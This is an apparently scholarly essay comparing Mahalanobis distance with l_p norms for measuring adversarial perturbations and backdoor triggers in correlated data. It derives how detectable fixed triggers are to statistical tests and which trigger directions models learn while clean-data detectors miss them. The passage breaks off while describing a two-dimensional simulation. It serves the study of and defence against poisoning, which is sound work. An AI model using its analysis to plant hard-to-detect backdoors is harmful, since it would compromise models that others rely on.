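# Mahalanobis distance and l_p norms as measures of perturbation size in correlated data

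## Background: perturbations, correlated features and two ways to measure size

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail, and how to prevent it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion alters an input before a finished model processes it, while poisoning alters the data from which the model learns. Researchers mostly measure the size of these alterations with an l_p norm, which depends only on how far each feature moved. The Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from the 1930s, also depends on how the features vary together in ordinary data, so the two measures can differ greatly when features are correlated.

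An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) writes it as x + δ, where x is the original vector of feature values and δ, the perturbation, is the vector of changes. The paper gives an example in which a viewer cannot see the changes to a photograph of a sleeping koala, but when the same attack algorithm is applied to a patient record used to predict diabetes, anyone comparing the original and altered rows would notice the changes.

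In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds training samples that carry a trigger, a perturbation that is often the same in every sample. The attacker usually labels these samples with a class they choose, and a model trained on the mixture learns to associate the trigger with that class. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows three triggers on a picture of a traffic sign: a square patch in the lower-right corner, a Hello Kitty image blended into the sign, and a warping too slight for people to see. The poisoned model classifies all three pictures as a speed limit of 20 but behaves normally on signs without a trigger. In clean-label poisoning, the altered samples keep their correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the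 model assigns to the attacker's class. In papers on adversarial examples, the same term means the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies.

An attack with no limit on size is trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a budget ε and allow only perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is the norm they have chosen. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, scales every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and uses budgets from 0.01 to 1. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and researchers compare these attacks by the size of the perturbations they find.

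Size is also used as a proxy for stealth, though this use is less well justified. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer who puts false information on a loan application. The application has to look credible to an expert, who will check income more closely than, say, the number of pets. Even for images, the paper notes, earlier work had found that two pictures can look alike to people but be far apart in l_p norm, such as a photograph and a rotated copy. Detectability is a more exact term than stealth, and means how well a stated test separates perturbed inputs from clean ones. It can be reported as a true positive rate at a given false positive rate, or as the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate.

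### The l_p norms

For a perturbation with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, the l_p norm is

(|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The l_1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, and the l_2 norm is its Euclidean length. As p grows, the l_p norm approaches the largest absolute change to any one feature, which is the l_inf norm. The l_0 "norm" counts the features that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the count. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats these as the standard way to measure an attacker's changes to an image.

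Different l_p norms give different sizes for the same perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) by 1/255 of the full range. The l_inf norm is 0.004, the l_2 norm 0.22 and the l_1 norm about 12. Researchers have often chosen between these norms based on what people can see or what a file can store. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the paper that introduced adversarial examples used l_2. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved to l_inf because pixels have limited precision, so a change smaller than one step of an 8-bit image (1/255) should not alter what the image shows.

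Work on backdoors tends to measure trigger size in l_2. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) write a trigger as αv, where v is a unit vector and α is the trigger's strength, so α is the trigger's l_2 norm. Wang and colleagues also measure a trigger's magnitude in l_2, but they say the attack's success depends partly on the trigger's direction and the distribution of the clean data, which the l_2 norm does not measure.

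The l_p norms ignore correlation between features, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the features are height and arm span, each expressed in standard deviations from the average, so that both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A perturbation of l_2 length 1 along (1, 1) is (0.71, 0.71), which increases both height and arm span and produces another ordinary body. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) is (0.71, −0.71), which increases height but reduces arm span, and moving in this direction soon produces a very rare body. Every l_p norm gives the two perturbations the same size, because these norms use only the absolute values of the coordinates and the perturbations differ only in the sign of one coordinate.

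### Covariance and the Mahalanobis size

The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the features tend to rise together. A feature's covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ contains all these covariances for the clean data. In the example, its rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

The variance of the data along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv, where ᵀ marks the transpose. The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions that Σ scales without turning, Σv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. For height and arm span, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), which gives standard deviations of 1.38 and 0.32. A direction along which clean data hardly vary, such as (1, −1), is called a low-variance direction.

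The Mahalanobis size of a perturbation is

m = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) use this quantity to limit the perturbations they train models against. They do so because limits borrowed from computer vision treat all features alike, even though features can be correlated. The number of dependents is correlated with age in credit applications, and the share of mutual friends is correlated with the ratio of followers in data on social-network spammers. When the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, Σ is the identity matrix and m is the l_2 norm.

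For two features of unit variance and correlation ρ, the formula multiplies out to

m² = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²).

The value of m depends on the sign of the product δ₁δ₂. For the perturbation along (1, 1), the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so m² = 0.1/0.19 = 0.53 and m = 0.73. For the one along (1, −1), the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9, so m² = 1.9/0.19 = 10 and m = 3.16. The table adds a third perturbation of the same length, which changes height but not arm span.

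| Perturbation | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf | Mahalanobis size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 3.16 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.29 |

Along an eigenvector, m is the length of the perturbation in standard deviations of the clean data: 1/1.38 = 0.73 and 1/0.32 = 3.16. In the third row, a height one standard deviation above average is not unusual by itself, but m is 2.29 because the arm span has not increased with it. The l_0 count ranks this perturbation as the smallest of the three because it changes only one feature, but its Mahalanobis size is about three times that of the perturbation that moves both features in the same direction.

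If the data are Gaussian, moving a point from the mean by δ multiplies its probability density by exp(−m²/2). The density falls to 77 percent of its peak for the perturbation along (1, 1), and to 0.7 percent for the one along (1, −1).

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the axes to lie along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, this turns the long thin ellipse of clean data into a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. A perturbation's Mahalanobis size is its Euclidean length after this change of coordinates. The perturbation along the ellipse's long axis shrinks from 1 to 0.73, and the one along its short axis grows from 1 to 3.16.

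Mahalanobis distance comes from physical anthropology. Mahalanobis defined it as a distance between two populations in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936), and *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020) traces it to his analysis of body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta. An attacker who adds the same trigger to every input also creates a second population, with the same covariance as the first and a mean shifted by δ. The Mahalanobis distance between the two populations is exactly m, which is why m matters to a test that tries to tell them apart.

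The Mahalanobis size of a perturbation depends on which data Σ describes, so anyone reporting it should specify the data. Erdemir and colleagues compute Σ both from the whole training set and from the class that the attacker wants to imitate. The two matrices differ because the covariance of the whole set also includes the differences between the class means. In the model of Flynn and colleagues, with two equally common classes centred at +μ and −μ and a covariance C within each, the pooled covariance is C + μμᵀ. A perturbation that points from one class mean towards the other therefore has a smaller Mahalanobis size under the pooled covariance than under C. In practice, one must also estimate Σ from a sample, which may be small or contain poisoned data.

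The covariance matrix Σ captures only linear relationships between features, so it misses some of what makes a change implausible. He et al. list seven properties of an imperceptible attack on tabular data and use Σ to measure only one of them, deviation from the data distribution. Excluding an age of 120, or a change to a field that nobody can alter, requires a separate rule.

### Rescaling each feature is not enough

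The l_2 norm of a change to a loan application depends on whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars, while the Mahalanobis size is the same either way. Standardising the features before taking a norm removes this dependence on units, but it doesn't account for correlation. Height and arm span in the example already have unit variance, so standardising them leaves the norm of a perturbation unchanged.

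Other weights don't distinguish the two perturbations either. If we multiply the first coordinate by w₁ and the second by w₂, the perturbations become (0.71w₁, 0.71w₂) and (0.71w₁, −0.71w₂). Their coordinates still have the same absolute values, so their l_p norms are equal for every p and every choice of weights. Several existing measures use such weights. Ballet and colleagues multiply each coordinate by the feature's importance, which they measure by its correlation with the outcome. The "sensitivity" score of He and colleagues divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, which gives 1.41 for both perturbations. Such weights can account for which features an expert will check or which ones vary little, and may be the right tool for that, but they cannot account for the fact that two features should move together.

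To account for correlations between features, the measure has to combine coordinates before it takes absolute values. Erdemir and colleagues write the general form as ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. A diagonal matrix Ω only rescales each feature separately. If Ω has off-diagonal entries and its square is Σ⁻¹, the l_2 norm of Ωδ is the Mahalanobis size.

### How far the two measures can diverge

Take any perturbation of l_2 length 1 and split it into components c₁, …, c_d along the eigenvectors of Σ. The squares of the components add up to 1, and

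m² = c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_d²/λ_d.

So m² is a weighted average of the numbers 1/λ. It lies between 1/λ_max and 1/λ_min, and it reaches those limits when the perturbation lies along the eigenvector with the largest or the smallest eigenvalue. Two perturbations of equal l_2 length can therefore differ in Mahalanobis size by a factor of at most √(λ_max/λ_min), the square root of the condition number of Σ. In the example, the condition number is 1.9/0.1 = 19, and its square root, 4.36, is the ratio of the two Mahalanobis sizes, 3.16 and 0.73.

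For two features with unit variance and correlation ρ, the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and the largest possible factor is its square root. At a correlation of 0.5 this factor is only 1.7, which one might ignore for many purposes, but at 0.99 it is 14. Adding features increases the factor even when no pair is more strongly correlated. With 100 features of unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the eigenvalues range from 0.1 to 90.1 and the factor is 30. If one feature is an exact linear function of the others, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, Σ has no inverse, and m is infinite for any perturbation that violates that linear relation.

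A common remedy is to add a constant c to every eigenvalue. The regularised Mahalanobis size is √(δᵀ(Σ + cI)⁻¹δ), where I is the identity matrix. With c = 1, the two perturbations in the example have sizes 0.59 and 0.95, a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.36. With c = 100, the factor is below 1.01, and the measure ranks perturbations almost as the l_2 norm does. The choice of c determines how closely the measure resembles the Mahalanobis distance or the l_2 norm, so a regularised size is hard to interpret without knowing c.

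### The size of a change and the distance of a point

The name "Mahalanobis distance" also belongs to a different quantity, the distance of a single point from the mean μ of the data:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

Here the vector in the formula is the whole deviation of the input from the average, most of which the attacker may have had nothing to do with. Adding a perturbation changes it as follows:

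D²(x + δ) = D²(x) + 2(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ + m².

The middle term depends on where the input started, and it can be negative. For example, a tall person with long arms, at (2, 2), has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.05 from the mean. Adding (0.71, 0.71) raises the distance to 2.78. Subtracting the same vector, which has the same Mahalanobis size of 0.73, lowers it to 1.33, so the altered record is more typical than the original. Over all clean inputs, the middle term averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2m. D² averages d, the number of features, over clean data, so it averages d + m² after the perturbation. With m² = 10, the average rises from 2 to 12 for two features and from 1,000 to 1,010 for a thousand.

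Papers use the name "Mahalanobis distance" for both quantities and for a few others. Orlov's encyclopaedia entry, *Mahalanobis distance*, defines it for any two vectors and any matrix. Chaudhuri applies it to two population means in one place and to an observation and a mean in another. The "Mahalanobis detector" in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) computes the distance from an input to the nearest class mean using features inside a neural network, so Σ is not the covariance of the input data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the name for μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, without the square root, to measure how easily two clusters can be told apart.

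The benchmark by He and colleagues shows how confusing the two measures can affect results. Their formula uses the difference between the altered and original inputs, so it gives the size of a perturbation, m, but they describe it as the distance between a point and a distribution, D. They count an altered input as an outlier when the value exceeds a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. That cut-off suits D, because for Gaussian data D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, but m² need not follow one.

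For two features and a 5 percent level, the cut-off is 2.45. Adding (0.71, −0.71) to a clean point at (−0.35, 0.35) moves it to (0.35, −0.35), which is the same distance from the mean, 1.58. The new point is an ordinary record, but m is 3.16, so the rule classifies it as an outlier. Adding (0.71, 0.71) to the tall person's record at (2, 2) moves it to a distance of 2.78, beyond the cut-off, but m is 0.73, so the rule does not flag it. If the benchmark's software follows the printed formula, its outlier rates are the shares of attacks with a large Mahalanobis size, not the shares of altered records that would look abnormal to someone who had never seen the originals.

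## Detection theory: which perturbations a statistical test can see

A defender must decide whether an input x is clean or is a clean input plus a perturbation δ. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, δ is the same for every input, and the defender knows μ, Σ and δ. The perturbed inputs are then Gaussian with mean μ + δ and the same covariance. No real defender knows this much, but this case gives an upper bound on how well a test can detect the perturbation, and the bound depends on δ only through its Mahalanobis size m.

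### A perturbation the defender knows

The likelihood ratio is the density of x among perturbed inputs divided by its density among clean ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate catches more perturbed inputs than one that flags every input whose ratio exceeds a cut-off. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the logarithm of the ratio is

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ − m²/2.

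Only the first term depends on x. It is a sum of the features weighted by Σ⁻¹δ, which engineers call a matched filter. *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters* (Vio and Andreani, 2021) derives it for faint astronomical signals in correlated noise. Over clean inputs, the sum has mean 0 and variance δᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ = m². Adding δ to every input raises the mean by m² and leaves the variance unchanged. Dividing the sum by m therefore gives a Gaussian score with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 over clean inputs and m over perturbed ones.

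Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Five percent of clean inputs score above 1.645, so at a 5 percent false alarm rate the test catches a share

Φ(m − 1.645)

of the perturbed inputs. The area under the curve is the probability that a random perturbed input scores higher than a random clean one, an identity that *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) uses for likelihood-ratio tests in general. The difference between two such scores has mean m and variance 2, so the area is

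Φ(m/√2).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio over perturbed inputs, is m² − m²/2 = m²/2. It measures how much evidence of tampering one perturbed input supplies on average. For the height and arm-span example, with correlation 0.9, the formulas give:

| Perturbation | l_2 | m | Area under the curve | Caught at 5% false alarms | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.26 |
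| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 74% | 2.6 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 94% | 5.0 |

All three perturbations have the same l_2 norm, but the best test detects fewer than one in five of the first kind and nearly all of the last. In the row for (1, 0), the weights Σ⁻¹δ are 5.26 for height and −4.74 for arm span, so the test uses the correlation to check whether the height is too large for the arm span. A test of height alone would detect 26 percent of these perturbations.

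The defender does not need to know how strong the perturbation is. Doubling δ doubles both the weights and the cut-off, so the same inputs exceed the cut-off. As Vio and Andreani point out, the only thing the defender can't do without knowing the strength is calculate the detection rate in advance.

### A perturbation in an unknown direction

A defender who doesn't know the direction of δ can still measure each input's Mahalanobis distance D from the mean. For clean Gaussian data, D² has a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A perturbation adds m² to the mean and makes the distribution a noncentral chi-squared, which again depends on δ only through m.

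The test that flags inputs far from the mean in whitened coordinates has the highest possible power against its worst direction. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this by averaging the likelihood ratio over all directions in those coordinates. The average depends only on the input's distance from the mean and increases with it, so flagging distant inputs gives the highest average power. This test also has the same power in every direction, so any test with more power in one direction must have less in another.

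With two features, ignorance of the direction costs little. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the detection rate falls from 94 to 82 percent for the perturbation along (1, −1), and from 18 to 9 percent for the one along (1, 1). The cost grows with the number of features because each one adds its own random variation to D². For the perturbation to be caught about half the time, m² has to be roughly 1.645 standard deviations of D²:

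m² ≈ 1.645 √(2d).

Clean images with 3,072 features, such as those in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, have a squared Mahalanobis distance D² of 3,072, give or take 78. A test that uses only D² has even odds of detecting a perturbation δ when its Mahalanobis length m is about 11. A defender who knows δ gets even odds at m = 1.645, whatever the number of features. At m = 3.16, the test that uses δ catches 94 percent of perturbed images, while the test that uses only D² catches 6.5 percent, barely more than its 5 percent false alarm rate.

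The required m grows as the fourth root of d, a law that *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) traces to earlier work on signals in Gaussian noise. The required m is about 5 for 100 features and 30 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Stricter error rates require a larger m. For CIFAR-sized images, limiting false alarms and misses to one in a thousand each requires an m of about 23, compared with 6.2 for the informed test.

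Partial knowledge of δ recovers much of the loss. If the defender knows which 10-dimensional subspace of the whitened data contains δ, a chi-squared test on those 10 coordinates reaches even odds of detection at m ≈ 3. A defender with a list of 1,000 candidate triggers can run the informed test for each, with a cut-off of 3.89 to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, and reaches even odds at m ≈ 3.9. The higher cut-off is needed because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Vio and Andreani warn that astronomers can severely underestimate their false alarm rate when they search a whole signal for its highest peak and then judge that peak as if they had chosen its position beforehand.

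### A trigger repeated over many inputs

A trigger that stays the same in every poisoned sample gives the defender more to work with, because averaging removes the variation of the clean data but not the trigger. The average of N triggered inputs has covariance Σ/N, so its shift has Mahalanobis size √N m. The natural test is the one that Harold Hotelling published in 1931, which compares averages using

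T² = N (x̄ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x̄ − μ),

where x̄ is the average of the N inputs. In practice Hotelling's test replaces Σ with an estimate, and the quality of that estimate matters when there are many features. With Σ known, T² follows the same chi-squared distribution as before, except that the trigger now adds N m² instead of m².

With 3,072 features, a test has even odds of detecting the perturbation when N m² is about 131. This takes 14 triggered inputs at m = 3.16 and about 250 at m = 0.73. When the number of features d is large, the smallest detectable m is proportional to d^(1/4)/√N, so collecting four times as many inputs halves it. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (Kim, 2026) extends this rate to unequal error targets.

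These counts apply when every input in the set carries the trigger. If only a share r does, the average moves by rδ and the trigger adds N r² m². At a poisoning rate of 5 percent and m = 3.16, the defender needs about 5,200 inputs, of which 260 carry the trigger. The mixture also has extra variance along δ, which spectral filters are designed to detect.

Detecting a trigger does not reveal what it looks like. When N m² is 131, the trigger accounts for only about 4 percent of the squared whitened length of the average difference, and the rest is chance variation. Aimoldin and colleagues calculate how this limits a defender who tries to remove a shift by deleting its estimated direction from the data. With 256 features and a total squared signal of 128, a 5 percent test detects the shift with probability 0.999, but the best correction that deletes one direction leaves about two thirds of the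 squared shift. The total squared signal must be well above √d for detection and comparable to d for removal.

Hotelling's test gains nothing from extra inputs if the perturbations point in unrelated directions. If each has size m but its own random direction in whitened coordinates, they largely cancel in the average, and T² rises by only about m² however many inputs there are. The defender can instead add up D² over the inputs, since each perturbation raises the expected sum by m². For 3,072 features and m = 3.16, this takes about 170 inputs to give an even chance of detection, whereas Hotelling's test takes 14 when the perturbations share a direction.

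When an attacker chooses δ after seeing the input, m may no longer determine how detectable the perturbation is. For example, suppose the attacker reflects every input through the mean, from x to 2μ − x. This perturbation has Mahalanobis size 2D(x), typically about 111 with 3,072 features. But a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so the reflected inputs have exactly the same distribution as the clean ones, and no test on the inputs can tell them apart. The reflection need not fool any model, but it shows that the formulas above apply to perturbations chosen independently of the input, such as a fixed trigger, and generally not to adversarial examples.

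Statistical tests have detected real adversarial examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested handwritten-digit images, Android malware and medical data. They chose a kernel test, which compares whole distributions, over Hotelling's test, which compares only means. About 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for confident detection. They conclude that such tests cannot identify single inputs, and note that later work found their approach vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks. In the Gaussian theory, a single input can be enough, but only when m is large compared with d^(1/4).

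### When the data are not Gaussian

Whatever the shape of the distribution, the score wᵀx separates clean from perturbed inputs by wᵀδ/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations. The largest separation any choice of weights w can achieve is m, at w = Σ⁻¹δ. If the data are Gaussian, no nonlinear test improves on the linear test with these weights. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (2026) explains that medical-imaging researchers use this linear test, called the Hotelling observer, when the full likelihood ratio is too hard to calculate.

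**Heavy tails.** Many real datasets have more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts, which helps the informed defender detect small perturbations. *Gaussian Assumption* (Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe, 2012) proves that the Gaussian has the least Fisher information about a shift among all noise distributions with covariance Σ. Fisher information determines the Kullback–Leibler divergence for small shifts, so that divergence is at least about m²/2.

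The ranking by m also holds for elliptical data, whose density is constant on the same ellipses as a Gaussian's but may fall off at a different rate. Delmas and Abeida (2026), in *The Gaussian data assumption does not always lead to the largest Cramér-Rao bound*, give the Fisher information of such data as Σ⁻¹ times a constant of at least 1. For a two-feature Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the constant is 1.30. The ranking also holds for large perturbations if the density falls steadily away from the mean. Whitening makes elliptical data spherically symmetric, so only the length of the whitened perturbation, m, can affect the result.

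The Gaussian formula's detection rates do not hold for non-Gaussian data. For a single feature that follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and unit variance, the best test at m = 5 catches about 60 percent of perturbed inputs with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, while the Gaussian formula gives 97 percent. *Robust statistics for deterministic and stochastic gravitational waves in non-Gaussian noise I* notes that the best statistic outside the Gaussian case depends on the strength of the signal, which also makes it harder to choose a test.

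A defender who does not know the direction does worse. Suppose each image's contrast multiplies the variance of all its features by the same factor, which varies across images with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. With 3,072 features, the standard deviation of D² rises from 78 to 317, and the m needed for even odds rises from 11 to about 23. Delmas and Abeida show that data made by giving Gaussian vectors a random scale always contain less information about the covariance than Gaussian data do. This suggests that perturbations that change the covariance but not the mean are also harder to detect in such data.

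Heavy-tailed features that are not elliptical can upset the ranking as well. *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks* (2019) uses independent Laplacian noise, which can describe the histograms of filtered natural images. If every feature has this distribution with unit variance, a change of δⱼ to one feature contributes

√2|δⱼ| + exp(−√2|δⱼ|) − 1

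to the divergence. This is close to δⱼ² for small changes, twice the Gaussian value, but it grows only in proportion to |δⱼ| for large ones. Compare a change of 4 to one feature with a change of 0.4 to each of 100 features. Both have m = 4, and for Gaussian data both would have a divergence of 8. For Laplacian data the concentrated change has a divergence of 4.7 and the spread-out one 13.4. In this case the l_1 norm, 4 against 40, ranks the two correctly where m cannot.

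When the data form several clusters, a perturbation with a larger m can be harder to detect. For example, one feature might have two equally common clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, so that the overall variance is 10. Adding 3 to every input gives m = 0.95, and the Gaussian formula gives a detection rate of 24 percent at 5 percent false alarms. The best test detects 82 percent, because half of the inputs land in the empty gap between the clusters and the other half land beyond the upper one. Adding 6 doubles m to 1.9, but the best test detects only 55 percent, because the lower cluster moves exactly onto the upper one. Every l_p norm also ranks these two perturbations in the wrong order. The ranking by m becomes correct if the defender knows which cluster each input came from and uses the covariance within that cluster.

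**Discrete features.** He and colleagues stress that tabular data often mix skewed numbers such as income with categories such as marital status. Adding 0.1 to everyone's number of dependents has a small Mahalanobis size, but a record with 2.1 dependents has clearly been altered. A simple check for whole numbers therefore does far better than the best linear test, whose separation is still given by m.

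Covariance can miss nonlinear dependence between features. Let the first feature x₁ be a standard Gaussian and the second be (x₁² − 1)/√2. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so Σ is the identity matrix and m equals the l_2 norm. All clean points lie on a parabola, and a shift of 0.01 in the second feature moves every point off it. The shift is therefore perfectly detectable even though m is only 0.01. A small m guarantees that linear tests have little power, but a nonlinear test may still detect the perturbation.

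Kernel tests can detect differences of this kind. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses one based on a distance that is zero only when the clean and perturbed distributions are identical. The test works on batches, so discarding a flagged batch can also discard clean inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack that leaves the true labels unchanged can raise a classifier's error rate only as far as it changes the distribution of the inputs. By the same argument, adding a fixed perturbation to Gaussian classes raises the error rate of any fixed classifier by at most 2Φ(m/2) − 1, where m is the perturbation's Mahalanobis norm, computed with the covariance within each class. This limit is 4 percentage points at m = 0.1 and 28 at m = 0.73. A fixed perturbation that is nearly undetectable within each class therefore does little damage to a model trained on clean data,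 but the limit does not cover a model that has learned to respond to a trigger.

The informed tests in this section all use distributions that a defender would have to learn from samples. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) shows that a detector with only samples can come arbitrarily close to the performance of any detector that knows both the clean and the backdoored distribution if, and only if, recognising out-of-distribution inputs is learnable for those distributions.

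## Theory of poisoning: which triggers a model learns

A backdoored model and a defender both have to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. The model has an advantage because triggered training samples are labeled differently from the clean samples they resemble, while the defender does not know which samples carry the trigger. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues both analyze which triggers a model learns best, and conclude that, among triggers of the same l_2 length, the most effective one lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. This conclusion depends on measuring the attacker's budget in l_2, and for one kind of model it reverses when the budget is measured by Mahalanobis distance.

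### Overlap between triggered and clean data

Wang and colleagues consider two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker picks each training sample with probability φ, adds the trigger δ to it, and labels it 0 whatever its true class. The learner can be any method that estimates the probability of class 1. Its risk is the average gap between the estimated probability and the correct probability, which is 0 for triggered inputs. The attack succeeds if, as the number of training samples n grows, the poisoned model's risks on clean and on triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's risk on clean inputs.

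Their upper bound on each risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture, which shrinks to zero with more data for many standard methods. The second does not shrink, and depends on how much of the clean data lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. The lower bound contains a similar term, the density of clean data about one trigger's length from the mean. Both terms measure how much triggered and clean inputs overlap. Where these inputs overlap in class 1, the training data contain both labels for the same kind of input, and more data cannot resolve the conflict. The bounds also depend on the poisoned share φ, since a large φ raises the risk on clean inputs and a small φ raises the risk on triggered ones.

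For Gaussian data, the effect of this overlap is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Consider only inputs of class 1, and suppose that 5 percent of them carry the trigger. The rule with the fewest errors assigns a triggered input to class 0 with probability

Φ(m/2 − 2.94/m),

where 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95/5. The trigger matters only through its Mahalanobis size m. In the height and arm-span example, the trigger of length 1 along (1, −1), with m = 3.16, succeeds 74 percent of the time, and the one along (1, 1), with m = 0.73, about once in 10,000 times. At m = 5 the success rate is 97 percent.

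A defender who measures only each input's distance from the mean does much worse at m = 5, catching about 9 percent of triggered inputs with 3,072 features and a 5 percent false alarm rate. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because in practice the model has to learn the trigger's direction from a limited number of samples, but it shows how much the labels help.

### The best direction and the necessary length

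Wang and colleagues prove that, if each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the attacker minimises both risks for a given l_2 length by pointing the trigger along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. Clean data thin out fastest in this direction, so the overlap is smallest. In the proof, they describe this choice as minimising δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which must be a slip, because it maximises that quantity.

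The theorem identifies the best direction but does not show that m correctly ranks the others. The lower bound contains m², but the upper bound contains the trigger's length divided by the standard deviation of the data along the trigger's direction. This ratio equals m when the trigger points along an eigenvector and is smaller than m otherwise. For a trigger that adds 1 to height and leaves arm span unchanged, the ratio is 1, while m is 2.29. The bounds therefore allow triggers to rank in a different order from the one m gives.

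The second part of the theorem concerns length. Suppose a clean model's risk falls in proportion to n^(−γ), for some γ > 0. Along the best direction, the trigger's squared length must then grow in proportion to ln n. The proof, which Wang and colleagues also give in an earlier version of the paper, puts a sufficient squared length at 32γλ_min ln n and calls anything below 2γλ_min ln n too short, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Dividing by λ_min turns these into thresholds for m²:

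32γ ln n and 2γ ln n.

The covariance no longer appears, so the required Mahalanobis size m along this direction depends only on the number of samples and the learning rate γ. With γ = 1/2 and 10,000 samples, m = 12 is enough and anything below 3 is too small. These constants are rough, so the growth rate is more informative. Going from 10,000 samples to a million raises the necessary m by only 22 percent.

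More training data calls for a larger trigger because success is defined by comparing the poisoned model with a clean model, which keeps improving as data is added. A trigger of fixed size has a fixed overlap with the clean data, and the errors from that overlap eventually exceed the clean model's errors. An attack that fails this test can still control the model's output nearly every time.

Without assuming Gaussian data, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) similarly conclude in *DSA* that attack success and clean accuracy both improve when triggered inputs fall where clean data are sparse.

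### Directions with no variance

When clean data have no variance in some direction, any trigger along that direction has infinite Mahalanobis size, and Wang and colleagues prove that it succeeds whatever its length. They prove the same for generative models and use the result to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work on images, whose pixels are highly redundant.

This theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the model's risk on the poisoned data shrinks as fast as a clean model's risk on clean data. In support, the paper notes that the function to be learned usually belongs to the same smoothness class in both cases. But to respond to a trigger of length 0.01, a model's output has to change from one class to the other over that distance, and for a length of 0.0001 the change has to be a hundred times steeper. A model biased toward smooth functions will need more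 data to learn the shorter trigger, or may never learn it if the bias is strong enough. The theorem fixes the trigger length and lets n grow, so it doesn't show how many samples are needed to learn a very short trigger.

### The two-dimensional simulation

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues drew 100 training points from two Gaussian classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 3 along the first axis and 1/2 along the second. They poisoned each point with probability 0.2, using triggers of length 1, 3 or 5 at five angles to the line between the class means. They trained a kernel smoother, which averages the labels of nearby training points. They repeated each experiment 20 times and measured errors on 1,000 test inputs.

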